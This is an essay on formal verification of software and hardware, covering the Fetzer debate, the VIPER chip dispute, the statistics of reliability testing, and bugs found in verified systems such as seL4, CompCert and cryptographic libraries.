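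Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten". He replied that running compilers and circuits are also physical things, so proofs about them face the same objection. He seems right. A proof about a circuit design removes one assumption from the proof about the program, but introduces others about transistors. He was less convincing when he said that assembly language, which is close to a processor's own instructions, does not lend itself to verification. He admitted that this might be "literally false" and explained that he had been thinking of missiles that reprogram themselves in flight. The editor, Peter Denning, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed Fetzer's paper and that it had been revised four times.

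The charge that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held concerns his first premise. His main target was Tony Hoare. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) collects Hoare's statements on the subject. In 1969 Hoare wrote that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" could in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise left out those four words when he copied the sentence from Fetzer, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed the omission. Barwise apologised but noted that the words do not settle the dispute, since "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

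Dudley had found another omission. Fetzer had quoted a 1986 essay in which Hoare called computers mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions, but had left out the next passage, where Hoare described these as principles and admitted that "all the actual evidence is against them". Yet in the same year, according to *Mathematical checking of programs* (1986), a message to an online forum about computer risks, Hoare called proof "a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs", though he at once qualified its effectiveness. He had already written in his 1969 paper that confidence in a program's results depended on the electronics. Fetzer was therefore attacking words that Hoare, a leading advocate of verification, had used, but not the considered position of Hoare or of most researchers. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the editor asked to put the dispute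 into perspective, blamed both sides and accused verification's supporters of overselling it.

### Verification as applied mathematics

Barwise, a logician at Stanford, thought the dispute was about a question much older than computers, which is how mathematics can apply to the physical world. A theorem about a model holds for a real object to the extent that the model fits the object. Usually nobody can prove that it fits, but evidence can justify a good deal of confidence. Dudley gave the example of a satellite, whose orbit astronomers can predict very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. Barwise argued that if Fetzer's argument ruled out program verification, it would also rule out the rest of applied mathematics, unless computers were special. He did not think they were, since engineers build computers and understand them well, so models of them are better than most.

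Barwise accused both sides of the Fallacy of Identification, his name for mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. Supporters of verification often wrote as if their theorems were about actual computers. Fetzer distinguished programs from machines but, in Barwise's view, made the same mistake about proofs. Fetzer took a real proof to be a list of formulas in an artificial language, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules, and dismissed mathematicians' published proofs as sketches. Barwise answered that such lists are only a model of proof, which logicians devised after mathematicians had been proving things for thousands of years.

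Bevier, Smith and Young had made a similar case, starting from the hardware. They conceded that a physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. A small difference can still matter, because even excellent relays would, by von Neumann's figures, cause about a thousand faults in one long calculation.

Computers also respond to small errors differently from satellites, which weakens Barwise's comparison. He argued that if the world is "continuous enough", assumptions that are nearly true will lead to conclusions that are nearly true. A slight error in a satellite's starting speed does put it only slightly out of place for a while. In a computer, a small drift in voltage usually has no effect, because the next gate restores the signal, but a drift large enough to flip a bit can change the answer completely. The model of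 perfect gates is therefore exactly right nearly all the time, but its occasional errors can be of any size. This is no reason to give up verification, but people need to measure how often the model fails.

Barwise worried more about the computer's surroundings than about the computer itself. He distinguished program correctness, where the program carries out the intended algorithm, from computer system correctness, where the whole system does the intended job in the world. The second requires a model of the users, including what they believe about the program and whether they can handle a mouse quickly. Compared with that, he wrote, modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake". He cited Smith's paper for cases in which a system had one kind of correctness but not the other.

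### What remains of "impossible"

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, thinks Fetzer's claim can be refuted very briefly. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that some specifications are logically equivalent to "true", and that every program meets them by logic alone, even when it is running on real hardware. For example, no machine can violate the requirement that the output be either 0 or something other than 0. This refutes the claim that nothing about a running program is provable, but only because the specification allows every possible behaviour. People want specifications that rule some behaviours out, and proving that a physical machine will avoid those behaviours requires at least one assumption about physics.

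With that correction, Fetzer's second premise holds, but it is much less dramatic than it sounded. Verification still gives conditional results, and Fetzer had never denied this. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a message to an online discussion group, Fetzer (1990) rejected the claim that proofs can absolutely guarantee a program's performance. He accepted that they provide relative and inconclusive evidence, and that they should be one method among several for assessing software. Charles Martin, who had been arguing with him, replied that he agreed with almost all of this.

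The third premise does not follow from the second. Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The Philosophical Problem of Induction, and the Problem of Fetzer*, writes that people verifying a system usually leave out hardware failures, overheating and faulty compilers, and often assume that nobody can break the encryption. He adds that someone has to deal with each of these assumptions, but not necessarily by formal proof. Paulson had criticised Fetzer in 1989, as had his Cambridge colleagues Michael Gordon and Avra Cohn, who had proved properties of a model of the VIPER processor. Fetzer nevertheless praised Cohn's paper on what proofs about hardware mean, saying it was sensitive to the issues he had raised.

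Some readers took the paper to imply much more than Fetzer's argument supports. In an online exchange (Decot and Flame Bait, 1990), the pseudonymous Flame Bait cited it to support doubts that anyone could write a program that proves programs correct. Such tools already existed, and Fetzer objected to what people might conclude from their results. The ten letter-writers' fear that the paper would mislead people therefore had some basis.

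Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois objected to Fetzer's word "inconclusive". He wrote that nothing conclusively guarantees a program's performance, certainly not testing, but that a proof lets people conclude that a program is free of "dumb coding errors". He thought specifications most needed testing. Colburn (1991), in *Program Verification, Defeasible Reasoning, and Two Views of Computer Science*, likewise argued that testing and proof are not always alternatives, because people also run programs to test algorithms, specifications and hypotheses about the world.

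Fetzer and Martin agreed that testing matters more as the consequences of failure get worse. Fetzer thought a purely formal assessment might be good enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy. Johnson replied with a case in which he thought proof would do better. He had heard that an X-ray machine had killed patients by emitting too much power after an operator typed too large a number. He would have put a limit in the one subroutine that turned on the power, so that a proof could show the program would never issue a command for a fatal amount.

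Leveson, who was an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, corrected him the same day. The Therac-25 had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. The cause was poor programming, not the operator's typing. Johnson's limit would have held throughout, and a proof of it would have been valid. The program needed to ensure that the filter was in place whenever the beam was on, but it could check this only through a sensor that might fail.

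## How much confidence tests and proofs can give, 1985 to 2012

In the late 1980s a mathematical proof became a selling point for a microprocessor. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British military laboratory in Malvern, had designed VIPER, a simple 32-bit processor for aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Kershaw (1987) wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that human error causes most accidents and that computers could prevent many of them, but that computers were not yet reliable enough to be put in charge of lives. He and his colleagues therefore wanted a processor with a precise specification and a proof that the circuit met it. *The Times* called the design "capable of being proved mathematically free of design faults", as MacKenzie (1996) recalls in *Knowing Machines*, and *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

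### What had been proved about VIPER

RSRE described the processor at four levels. The top level specifies what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The next level, the major-state machine, divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The block model shows the main components and their connections, and the lowest level lists the individual gates. A complete proof would have connected the top level to the gates.

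| Connection | Evidence | State in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | Computer-checked proof, over 1 million steps | Complete |
| Top level to blocks | Computer-checked analysis, over 7 million steps | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |
| Gates to chip | Tests, and a second independent design | Outside the reach of proof |

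John Cullyer of RSRE had proved the first connection by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge then spent six months proving it with HOL, a proof assistant, and found that the hand proof could not be right, because the description of the major states contained errors. For example, in the description, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have this error. According to Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents, so her proof had corrected a description that was apparently never used to build the chips.

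The completed proof also did not cover arithmetic. Both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that expression meant. The block model did describe the arithmetic, but RSRE had supplied part of the model as a drawing. Cohn had to translate the drawing into logic, guessing some of the connections from the names of the lines, and in her first version she swapped two of them. She noticed only by chance, after deducing plausible results from the wrong model. She eventually derived what the block model does for each instruction, assuming that nobody resets the machine and that the memory always responds, but she did not finish comparing the results with the top level.

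NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that was verifying a processor of its own. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) accepted only Cohn's first proof as complete. RSRE had checked the connection between blocks and gates by a method it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test can stand for two. With enough such savings, a few thousand patterns can replace an impossibly large number, provided that together they cover every case, which nobody had proved. The savings were also too small for the 32-bit arithmetic unit, so RSRE checked it in eight slices of 4 bits and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the unit as a whole.

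Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt found another gap, this one in VIPER's top-level formal specification. VIPER stops when signed arithmetic overflows, but the specification never mentions signed numbers. A programmer therefore could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program adds two integers correctly, even if every other part of the verification had been complete.

The two reviewers concluded that VIPER had been "extensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. In a foreword to their report, Kershaw agreed that more work remained and accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can prove anything about a physical device in the strict mathematical sense. Another account, *VIPER project*, traces most of the project's problems to the interfaces between its formal languages. Nobody had found a design fault in the chips.

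### A lawsuit about the word "proof"

Cohn had objected to advertisements that promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. A buyer might reasonably have taken that to mean design failures were impossible. *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip* (Randell, 1990) relays a press story that the first commercial user, an Australian maker of railway signals, had threatened to sue for misrepresentation. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English company that had bought rights to sell VIPER tools, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was false.

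Charter went into liquidation before the case reached a hearing, so no court ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. The company's losses also had other causes. VIPER was slow, and buyers preferred processors whose faults they already knew. A minister had told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988), but by the time of the lawsuit only one defence project had adopted it.

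In 1987 Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, and two colleagues predicted that a court would soon have to decide what counts as a proof. They reasoned that mathematicians of different periods had accepted different kinds of argument, and that these differences would matter once money and regulation depended on proofs.

The VIPER dispute fits that prediction fairly well. Robert Boyer and J Moore, colleagues of Brock and Hunt, used "proof" in the same strict sense as Fetzer, to mean a list of formulas derived by fixed rules. Martyn Thomas, who ran a British software company, replied that by this standard most of mathematics is unproven, and that the arguments mathematicians accept were good enough for him. Although Dijkstra had attacked De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, he disliked leaving proofs to machines because he thought nobody could delegate understanding. The Ministry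 of Defence took the formal side in April 1991, when it issued a standard that ranks a "Formal Proof" above a "Rigorous Argument" of the kind found in scientific journals.

MacKenzie expected the next disputes to be about the rules of logic used in formal proofs. HOL, for instance, uses the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, and some mathematicians reject this law for infinite sets. A dispute over such a rule seems less likely to lead to a lawsuit than one over a gap in a chain of proofs. Most of the VIPER reviewers' complaints would have been valid under any of these definitions of proof, since even mathematicians with less strict standards expect an argument to cover all the cases.

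He found more serious disagreement in the arithmetic of fractions. Computers store them with a limited number of digits, and manufacturers handled rounding and very small numbers differently. Four types of calculator gave answers to one compound-interest problem that ranged from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18. A committee of engineers began negotiating a common standard in 1977, and the standards bodies approved it in 1985. Much of the argument concerned numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest that the ordinary 32-bit format can hold at full precision. Take X = 2⁻¹²⁶ and Y = 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶. Their difference is 2⁻¹²⁷. A machine from the Digital Equipment Corporation, the leading maker of minicomputers, replaced this difference with zero, so (Y − X) + X gave X. The scheme that won gives Y, but very small numbers lose some of their digits and the hardware is more complicated. A proof about a numerical program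 therefore depends on rules of arithmetic that a committee chose by vote.

### Deaths involving computers

Accident records provide another way to judge the value of proofs. MacKenzie compiled every reported accidental death up to the end of 1992 in which a computer seemed to have played an important part. His main source was Peter Neumann's record of computer failures, kept for a professional newsletter.

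| Main cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients |
| Physical causes, mostly radio interference | 48 |
| Software error | 30 |
| Too little information | 9 |

MacKenzie gave the total as 1,100 ± 1,000. The wide margin allows for cases that a stricter critic would exclude and for accidents that English-language newspapers never reported.

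The deaths in the top row mostly involved computers that did what their designers intended. At a hospital in Staffordshire, a new program for planning radiotherapy corrected for the patient's distance from the machine. The staff did not know this and kept making the correction by hand, so about 1,000 patients received too little radiation over nine years. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, under attack from small boats, believed it was descending towards them. The ship's large display could not show changes of altitude. Before an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the pilots probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed both settings as two digits.

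All but two of the deaths from software error happened on one evening in February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact binary form, which caused an error of about one part in a million. Programmers had improved the conversion in most of the software but missed one place, so different parts of the program used different times, and the difference grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, during which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. The Army knew of the error but presumed that nobody would run a battery for so long without restarting it, which takes about a minute. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack. A proof would have had to include the Army's presumption among its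 assumptions, and somebody might then have asked the soldiers whether it was true.

By this count, perfect software would have prevented about 3 per cent of the deaths. But the percentages depend heavily on three aviation disasters, which account for 816 of the 988 deaths in the top row. A critic could argue that one of them, the shooting down of a Korean airliner by Soviet forces after a navigation error, hardly belongs in the survey. MacKenzie also suspected that software errors go unreported because they leave no wreckage. Deaths are also only part of the harm. The Therac-25 radiation machine accounts for the other two deaths from software error, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses. The survey's better-supported finding is that technical failure alone was seldom the cause. In 1992, that was a good reason to consider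 displays and training before spending safety money on a proof.

### How long a test would have to run

Proof had its advocates because the alternative, testing, has a limit that anyone can calculate. A program with a fault does the same thing every time it gets the same input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures can be treated as random. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then

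> e^(−λt)

Suppose that it passes such a test. If λ were larger than −ln(a)/t, the chance of passing would have been less than a. Statisticians therefore say, with confidence 1 − a, that

> λ ≤ −ln(a) / t

For 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is about 3. A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure probably fails no more than 3 times in 10,000 hours, and the test supports nothing stronger. Turning the formula round gives the length of test that a target requires:

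| Largest acceptable failure rate per hour | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years |

The last row is the relevant one for airliners, because aviation regulators expect a failure that would bring down the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Even 63 per cent confidence would require a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once reduces 342,000 years to 342. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that nobody changes the program afterwards.

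Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible ways round this in the 1993 journal version of their paper on life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how the intervals between failures lengthen as programmers remove faults, would still need far too much testing. Another option was to combine several versions of a program, each tested to a modest level, but checking that the versions fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system. They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, with or without redundancy.

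In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a tester should expect from a system after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester began with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system will survive another t hours is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

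After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is one half. The chance of surviving 100 million hours, a plausible total for a fleet of aircraft, is about 1 in 10,000. A tester can reach a higher estimate only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and then most of the confidence comes from that belief rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining other sources of such belief, including good engineering practice and experience with similar systems, helps but does not give the confidence that the most critical systems require.

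Both papers are about what anyone can demonstrate, and the aircraft may be much safer than the evidence shows. But a regulator who must decide before the first flight can rely only on that evidence.

### Adding a proof to the calculation

A proof supplies evidence of a kind that hours of testing cannot, because it concerns whether the program has any faults at all. It can enter a probability estimate through one question, whether the proof or anything it relies on is wrong. Call that possibility D, for doubt. It includes an unsound proof checker, a false assumption and a specification that leaves out something people needed. The chance of failure is then

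> P(failure) = P(D) × P(failure if D) + P(not D) × P(failure if not D)

Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most

> P(D) + P(failure if not D)

The last term covers anything that can go wrong even if the proof and its assumptions hold, such as a physical fault outside the proof's scope.

Suppose engineers are assessing a program that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. They put the chance of a relevant mistake in the proof or its assumptions at 1 in 100, and the chance that a hardware fault makes a correct program fail at 1 in 100,000 per emergency. The simple bound gives about 1 in 100, nearly all of it from doubt about the proof. This is very pessimistic, because it assumes that a program with a mistake in its proof always fails. If tests suggest that even such a program would fail in no more than 1 emergency in 1,000, the fuller formula gives 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or 2 in 100,000,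 a figure that neither the proof nor the tests could have supported alone.

Proof helps even more with long periods of use. If there is a 99 per cent chance that a program has no design faults, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it will never fail because of one, even in 100 million hours. Based on testing alone, a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting that long.

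The 99 per cent is hard to justify because it is a judgement about people and tools as much as about mathematics. The VIPER case shows the danger of setting it too high. Cullyer's careful hand proof of the simplest link was wrong, and the press treated the whole chain as finished when only one link was. A better estimate would require finding out how often completed proofs of similar systems later turned out to have missed something.

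### A channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Littlewood and John Rushby of SRI, a California research institute, applied the same idea to systems with two different channels. In a reactor, for example, either channel can trigger a shutdown. Channel A is a complicated program that engineers have tested thoroughly. Channel B is much simpler, and they have proved it correct. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if a design fault will never cause it to fail.

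Let p be the chance that A fails in a given emergency, and q the chance that B is not perfect. The chance that both channels fail is then at most

> p × q

This multiplication rests on a weaker assumption than the one Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited. The system doesn't fail if B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails in every emergency in which A does. The bound therefore already allows for emergencies that are difficult for both programs. Multiplying p and q is valid because B's imperfection is a property of its design that stays the same from one emergency to the next. Once p and q are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no further information about whether A will fail next time.

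Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100. The system then fails in at most 1 emergency in 100,000. The earlier formula, with emergencies in place of hours, gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 99 per cent confidence. Supporting the figure of 1 in 1,000 for A takes about 4,600 simulated emergencies, while supporting 1 in 100,000 for the whole system by tests alone would take about 460,000.

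In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, and this is where dependence returns. Someone who finds out that A is worse than expected may have reason to think worse of B too, because the same people may have misunderstood the reactor when they wrote the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for the case in which such a shared mistake ruins both channels. The bound becomes

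> C + (1 − C) × p × q

If C is 1 in 10,000, the total rises to about 11 in 100,000, ten of which come from the shared mistake. More testing of A or a better proof of B would hardly change the total. A better way to improve this system is to have the requirements examined by people who had no part in writing them.

The bound covers only design faults in the two channels. Engineers must account separately for hardware failures, the device that combines the two shutdown signals, and unnecessary shutdowns. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive in a power station, and an unneeded takeover by the second channel could be fatal in an aircraft. Channel B must also be simple enough for perfection to be believable, so the method does not help with a large program that has no simple backup.

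### The Pentium division error

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers and got different results on different computers. He eventually traced the problem to the Pentium, then Intel's newest processor, which sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium divided in steps similar to those of long division by hand. At each step it used the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a table. Five table entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Most divisions never reached these entries, but when one did, the wrong digit left a remainder too large for later steps to correct.

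Intel estimated that the Pentium division error affected one in nine billion divisions of random numbers, and that a typical spreadsheet user would meet it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated once every 24 days. The estimates differed because Intel assumed that users did about 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers, while IBM assumed millions a day on numbers more likely to trigger the error. Any failure rate estimated from tests depends on similar assumptions about inputs. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million for the cost.

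Testing could also find the error, though it is often presented as something that only a proof could have found. A tester needs about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. A simulation of the circuit before manufacture could not feasibly run that many, but a finished Pentium could do so in a few hours, although comparing the answers with an independent source would take longer. Intel's own testers found the error at about the same time as Nicely, when the chip was already on sale.

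A proof could have found this fault before any chip was made. Division has a short and undisputed specification, and the method has a loop invariant, which is that the remainder stays within a fixed multiple of the divisor. Proving that every step preserves the invariant requires checking every table entry that a remainder can reach, and the check fails at a wrong entry. Within two years several groups had published computer-checked proofs of this division method. In 1995 Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division program correct for the K5 processor made by Intel's competitor AMD. Intel hired verification specialists, and by 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues had reported that proofs had largely replaced the usual pre-manufacture testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions.

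Progress was slower where specifications were harder to write. Microcode, the built-in programs that carry out a processor's complicated instructions, has little documentation, and its meaning keeps changing during the design. Davis, Slobodova and Swords, who worked at the processor maker Centaur, wrote in *Microcode Verification* (2014) that little had been published on verifying microcode. Most companies have combined methods. Bourgeat (2022) describes standard practice as a mixture of testing particular cases and proving particular properties.

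### Why most software works without proof

In his 1996 essay *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Tony Hoare revisited his view from the 1970s that it was reasonable to expect errors to limit the size of programs. By the 1990s, telephone networks ran on many millions of lines of code that were changed thousands of times a year, yet the networks rarely collapsed.

Hoare cited MacKenzie's survey as evidence that software errors had been less dangerous than predicted, though he put the deaths they caused at "ten or so" and the survey lists 30. He credited methods that other engineers also use. Programmers inspected one another's designs and ran many tests aimed at likely weaknesses. They added checks that should never be needed, much as a bridge builder uses more steel than the calculation requires. They also kept correcting products already in use. Hoare thought tests were most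 valuable for revealing weaknesses in the way people worked, so that they could correct the method as well as the program. By his account, proof had played a small direct part, but research on it had taught programmers to think in terms of preconditions, invariants and well-defined interfaces.

Measurements from IBM help to explain how a program can contain many errors and still be reliable. Edward Adams reported in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's large software products each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A small number of faults caused most of the failures, and users encountered those early. Removing them makes a program much more reliable, but a proof of correctness would have to rule out all the other faults too.

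This success does not contradict Butler and Finelli, because it relies on an amount of testing that they said no laboratory could do. A million computers running the same program for a year accumulate 8.8 billion hours, more than the 3 billion needed to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The users do this testing and suffer the failures. That is tolerable for a word processor, where a failure might lose a letter and the fault can be corrected in the next version. The makers of a new airliner or reactor need the confidence before it enters service, and they cannot rely on the record of an earlier product unless the new one is really the same.

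## Defects found in formally verified software, 2009 to 2026

Engineers can judge how likely a proof is to have missed something only from the record of earlier proofs. That record was thin when the VIPER reviewers reported in 1991, but it has grown since 2009, when researchers finished a proof about an entire operating-system kernel. People have since searched verified compilers, servers and encryption software for defects and found them in four places. The specification may misstate or omit what people wanted. The model of the machine, or an assumption about its surroundings, may be false. Part of the running system may be code that nobody has proved. The proof tool may accept something false.

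### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware for all other programs, so a mistake in it can undermine every one of them. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA designed seL4, a small kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, to be formally verified. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes how they specified what every kernel operation should do, then proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and never writes to memory it should leave alone.

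"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009) lists the assumptions behind its proof. The compiler must translate the C code correctly. The assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, because the proof does not cover them. The hardware must behave as described, including its caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code for one type of processor matches the C code. The assumption about hardware remains, although real processors leak information through timing and occasionally miscalculate.

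Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected a second kernel of this kind to need about six person-years of proof. Donaldson (2026) reports that the proofs connecting the specification to the code run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of C. He also cites a study of large proofs, including seL4's, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

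Changes also took a lot of work. When the team added a new mechanism for replying to requests between programs, updating the proofs took about a person-year. That is far less than twenty, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had been too pessimistic about proofs of modified programs, but few software projects could devote that much work to one feature.

The same authors had demanded objective evidence that proofs find errors, and the seL4 project provided some. The team found 160 errors in the C code while proving it correct, and testing and early use had found only 16 of them. Most were slips such as typing mistakes or misreadings of the more detailed design. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of proof, because developers test research prototypes less thoroughly than products, but 144 missed errors is still a lot for fewer than 9,000 lines of code.

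In an American military research programme, engineers installed the finished seL4 kernel on the computer of an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of one of the separate systems running on it. Klein and other members of the project reported in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the attackers could not break into the others. This is modest evidence by the standards of Butler and Finelli, but it is stronger evidence than the same number of hours of random testing would provide, because attackers look for weaknesses on purpose.

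### CompCert under random testing

The best comparison of proved and unproved code comes from compilers. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French institute Inria wrote CompCert, a C compiler, in the proof assistant Coq and proved that the assembly code it produces does what the C program specifies. According to Donaldson, the development has 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof.

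Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids constructs whose result the C standard leaves open, so if the same program gives different outputs when compiled by different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they reported more than 325 previously unknown errors after three years of testing. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated some.

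CompCert's wrong translations came from its unverified front end, which reads the C text and works out the types. One of six such errors involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should always evaluate to 1 because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. CompCert returned 0 because it treated the comparison as one between unsigned numbers, for which the bits of −1 stand for 4,294,967,295. Leroy later extended the proof to cover the type conversions that had caused some of the errors.

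Two more errors lay in the model of the target machine. CompCert produced an instruction that set aside 44,432 bytes of memory, but the processor's instruction format has only 16 bits for that number, which limits it to 32,768. The formal description of the processor had no such limit, and neither did Bentley's integers. The damage was small because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had relied on it to do. The Utah group also observed a few crashes.

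Csmith found no wrong translations in the proved part of CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find none in any part, after about six years of processor time. This result is meaningful because the same kind of test had found many errors in the other compilers' optimisers, the middle stages that make programs faster, and Leroy's group had proved those stages in CompCert. CompCert was also smaller and optimised less than its rivals, which accounts for some of the difference. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic or recursion, so the test did not cover either.

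### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even if messages arrive late or computers crash. This is notoriously hard to program correctly. All three systems had computer-checked proofs.

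The four researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others made them return wrong results to users. Eleven bugs were in the unproved code that connects the proved core to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the rules by which the computers reach agreement, the difficult part that the proofs covered.

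In Chapar, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that allows duplicate delivery. In Verdi, a server restarting after a crash could fail to open the file with its saved data, treat the file as missing, and carry on without it. One of the tool errors could make an interrupted check count as a success.

The Chapar bug shows that the four places overlap. An engineer could fix it either by making the connecting code discard repeated messages or by dropping the assumption and proving the core again. Fonseca and his colleagues classified it by where the faulty code was, which is reasonable because repairing the connecting code takes much less work. They also wrote a tool that tests the boundary between proved and unproved code and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

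Tests at the boundary can miss defects if the tester shares the programmer's mistaken beliefs. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) examined the payment software he had built for his restaurant near Seattle. The till, the card terminal and the payment company's server must agree on whether a customer has paid. Dubray used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach. His model had only about a hundred such states, and the search took less than a second. The model checker helped him find seven gaps in how the software handled failures, such as ways to lose track of a payment that had gone through.

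Dubray then sent a single request to the payment company's own test server and found that its replies had a different form from the one his code expected, so a whole series of recovery steps could never run. His tests had missed this because they used an imitation of the server, built on the same misreading, which always agreed with the code. Dubray acknowledges that he was assessing his own system with AI models of the same family that had written it. The episode is still a clear example of a false assumption that neither proof nor testing against the imitation would have revealed.

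### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic libraries, which provide encryption and digital signatures to other programs, suit verification well because the mathematics has a published definition and mistakes can expose users' messages. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) describes HACL*, a library he helped to write and which Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from 245,000 lines of proved source, plus 1,800 lines of hand-written C connecting code that has no proof.

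In nine years of HACL* use, developers twice found mistakes in its specifications, and each time they had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found mistakes in the 1,800 lines, for example in code that handles the order in which different machines store the bytes of a number. Those lines are about 1 per cent of the code users run.

Libcrux, a newer library, and the related hpke-rs come from Karthikeyan Bhargavan's company, Cryspen. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), which calls the company CE Labs, Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software lists thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries that had escaped verification. Nine were in unverified code. One of them, another byte-order mistake, caused real messages to fail to decrypt in the part of the messaging app Signal that guards against future quantum computers. In another, a counter overflow allowed a number that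 must never repeat to be reused.

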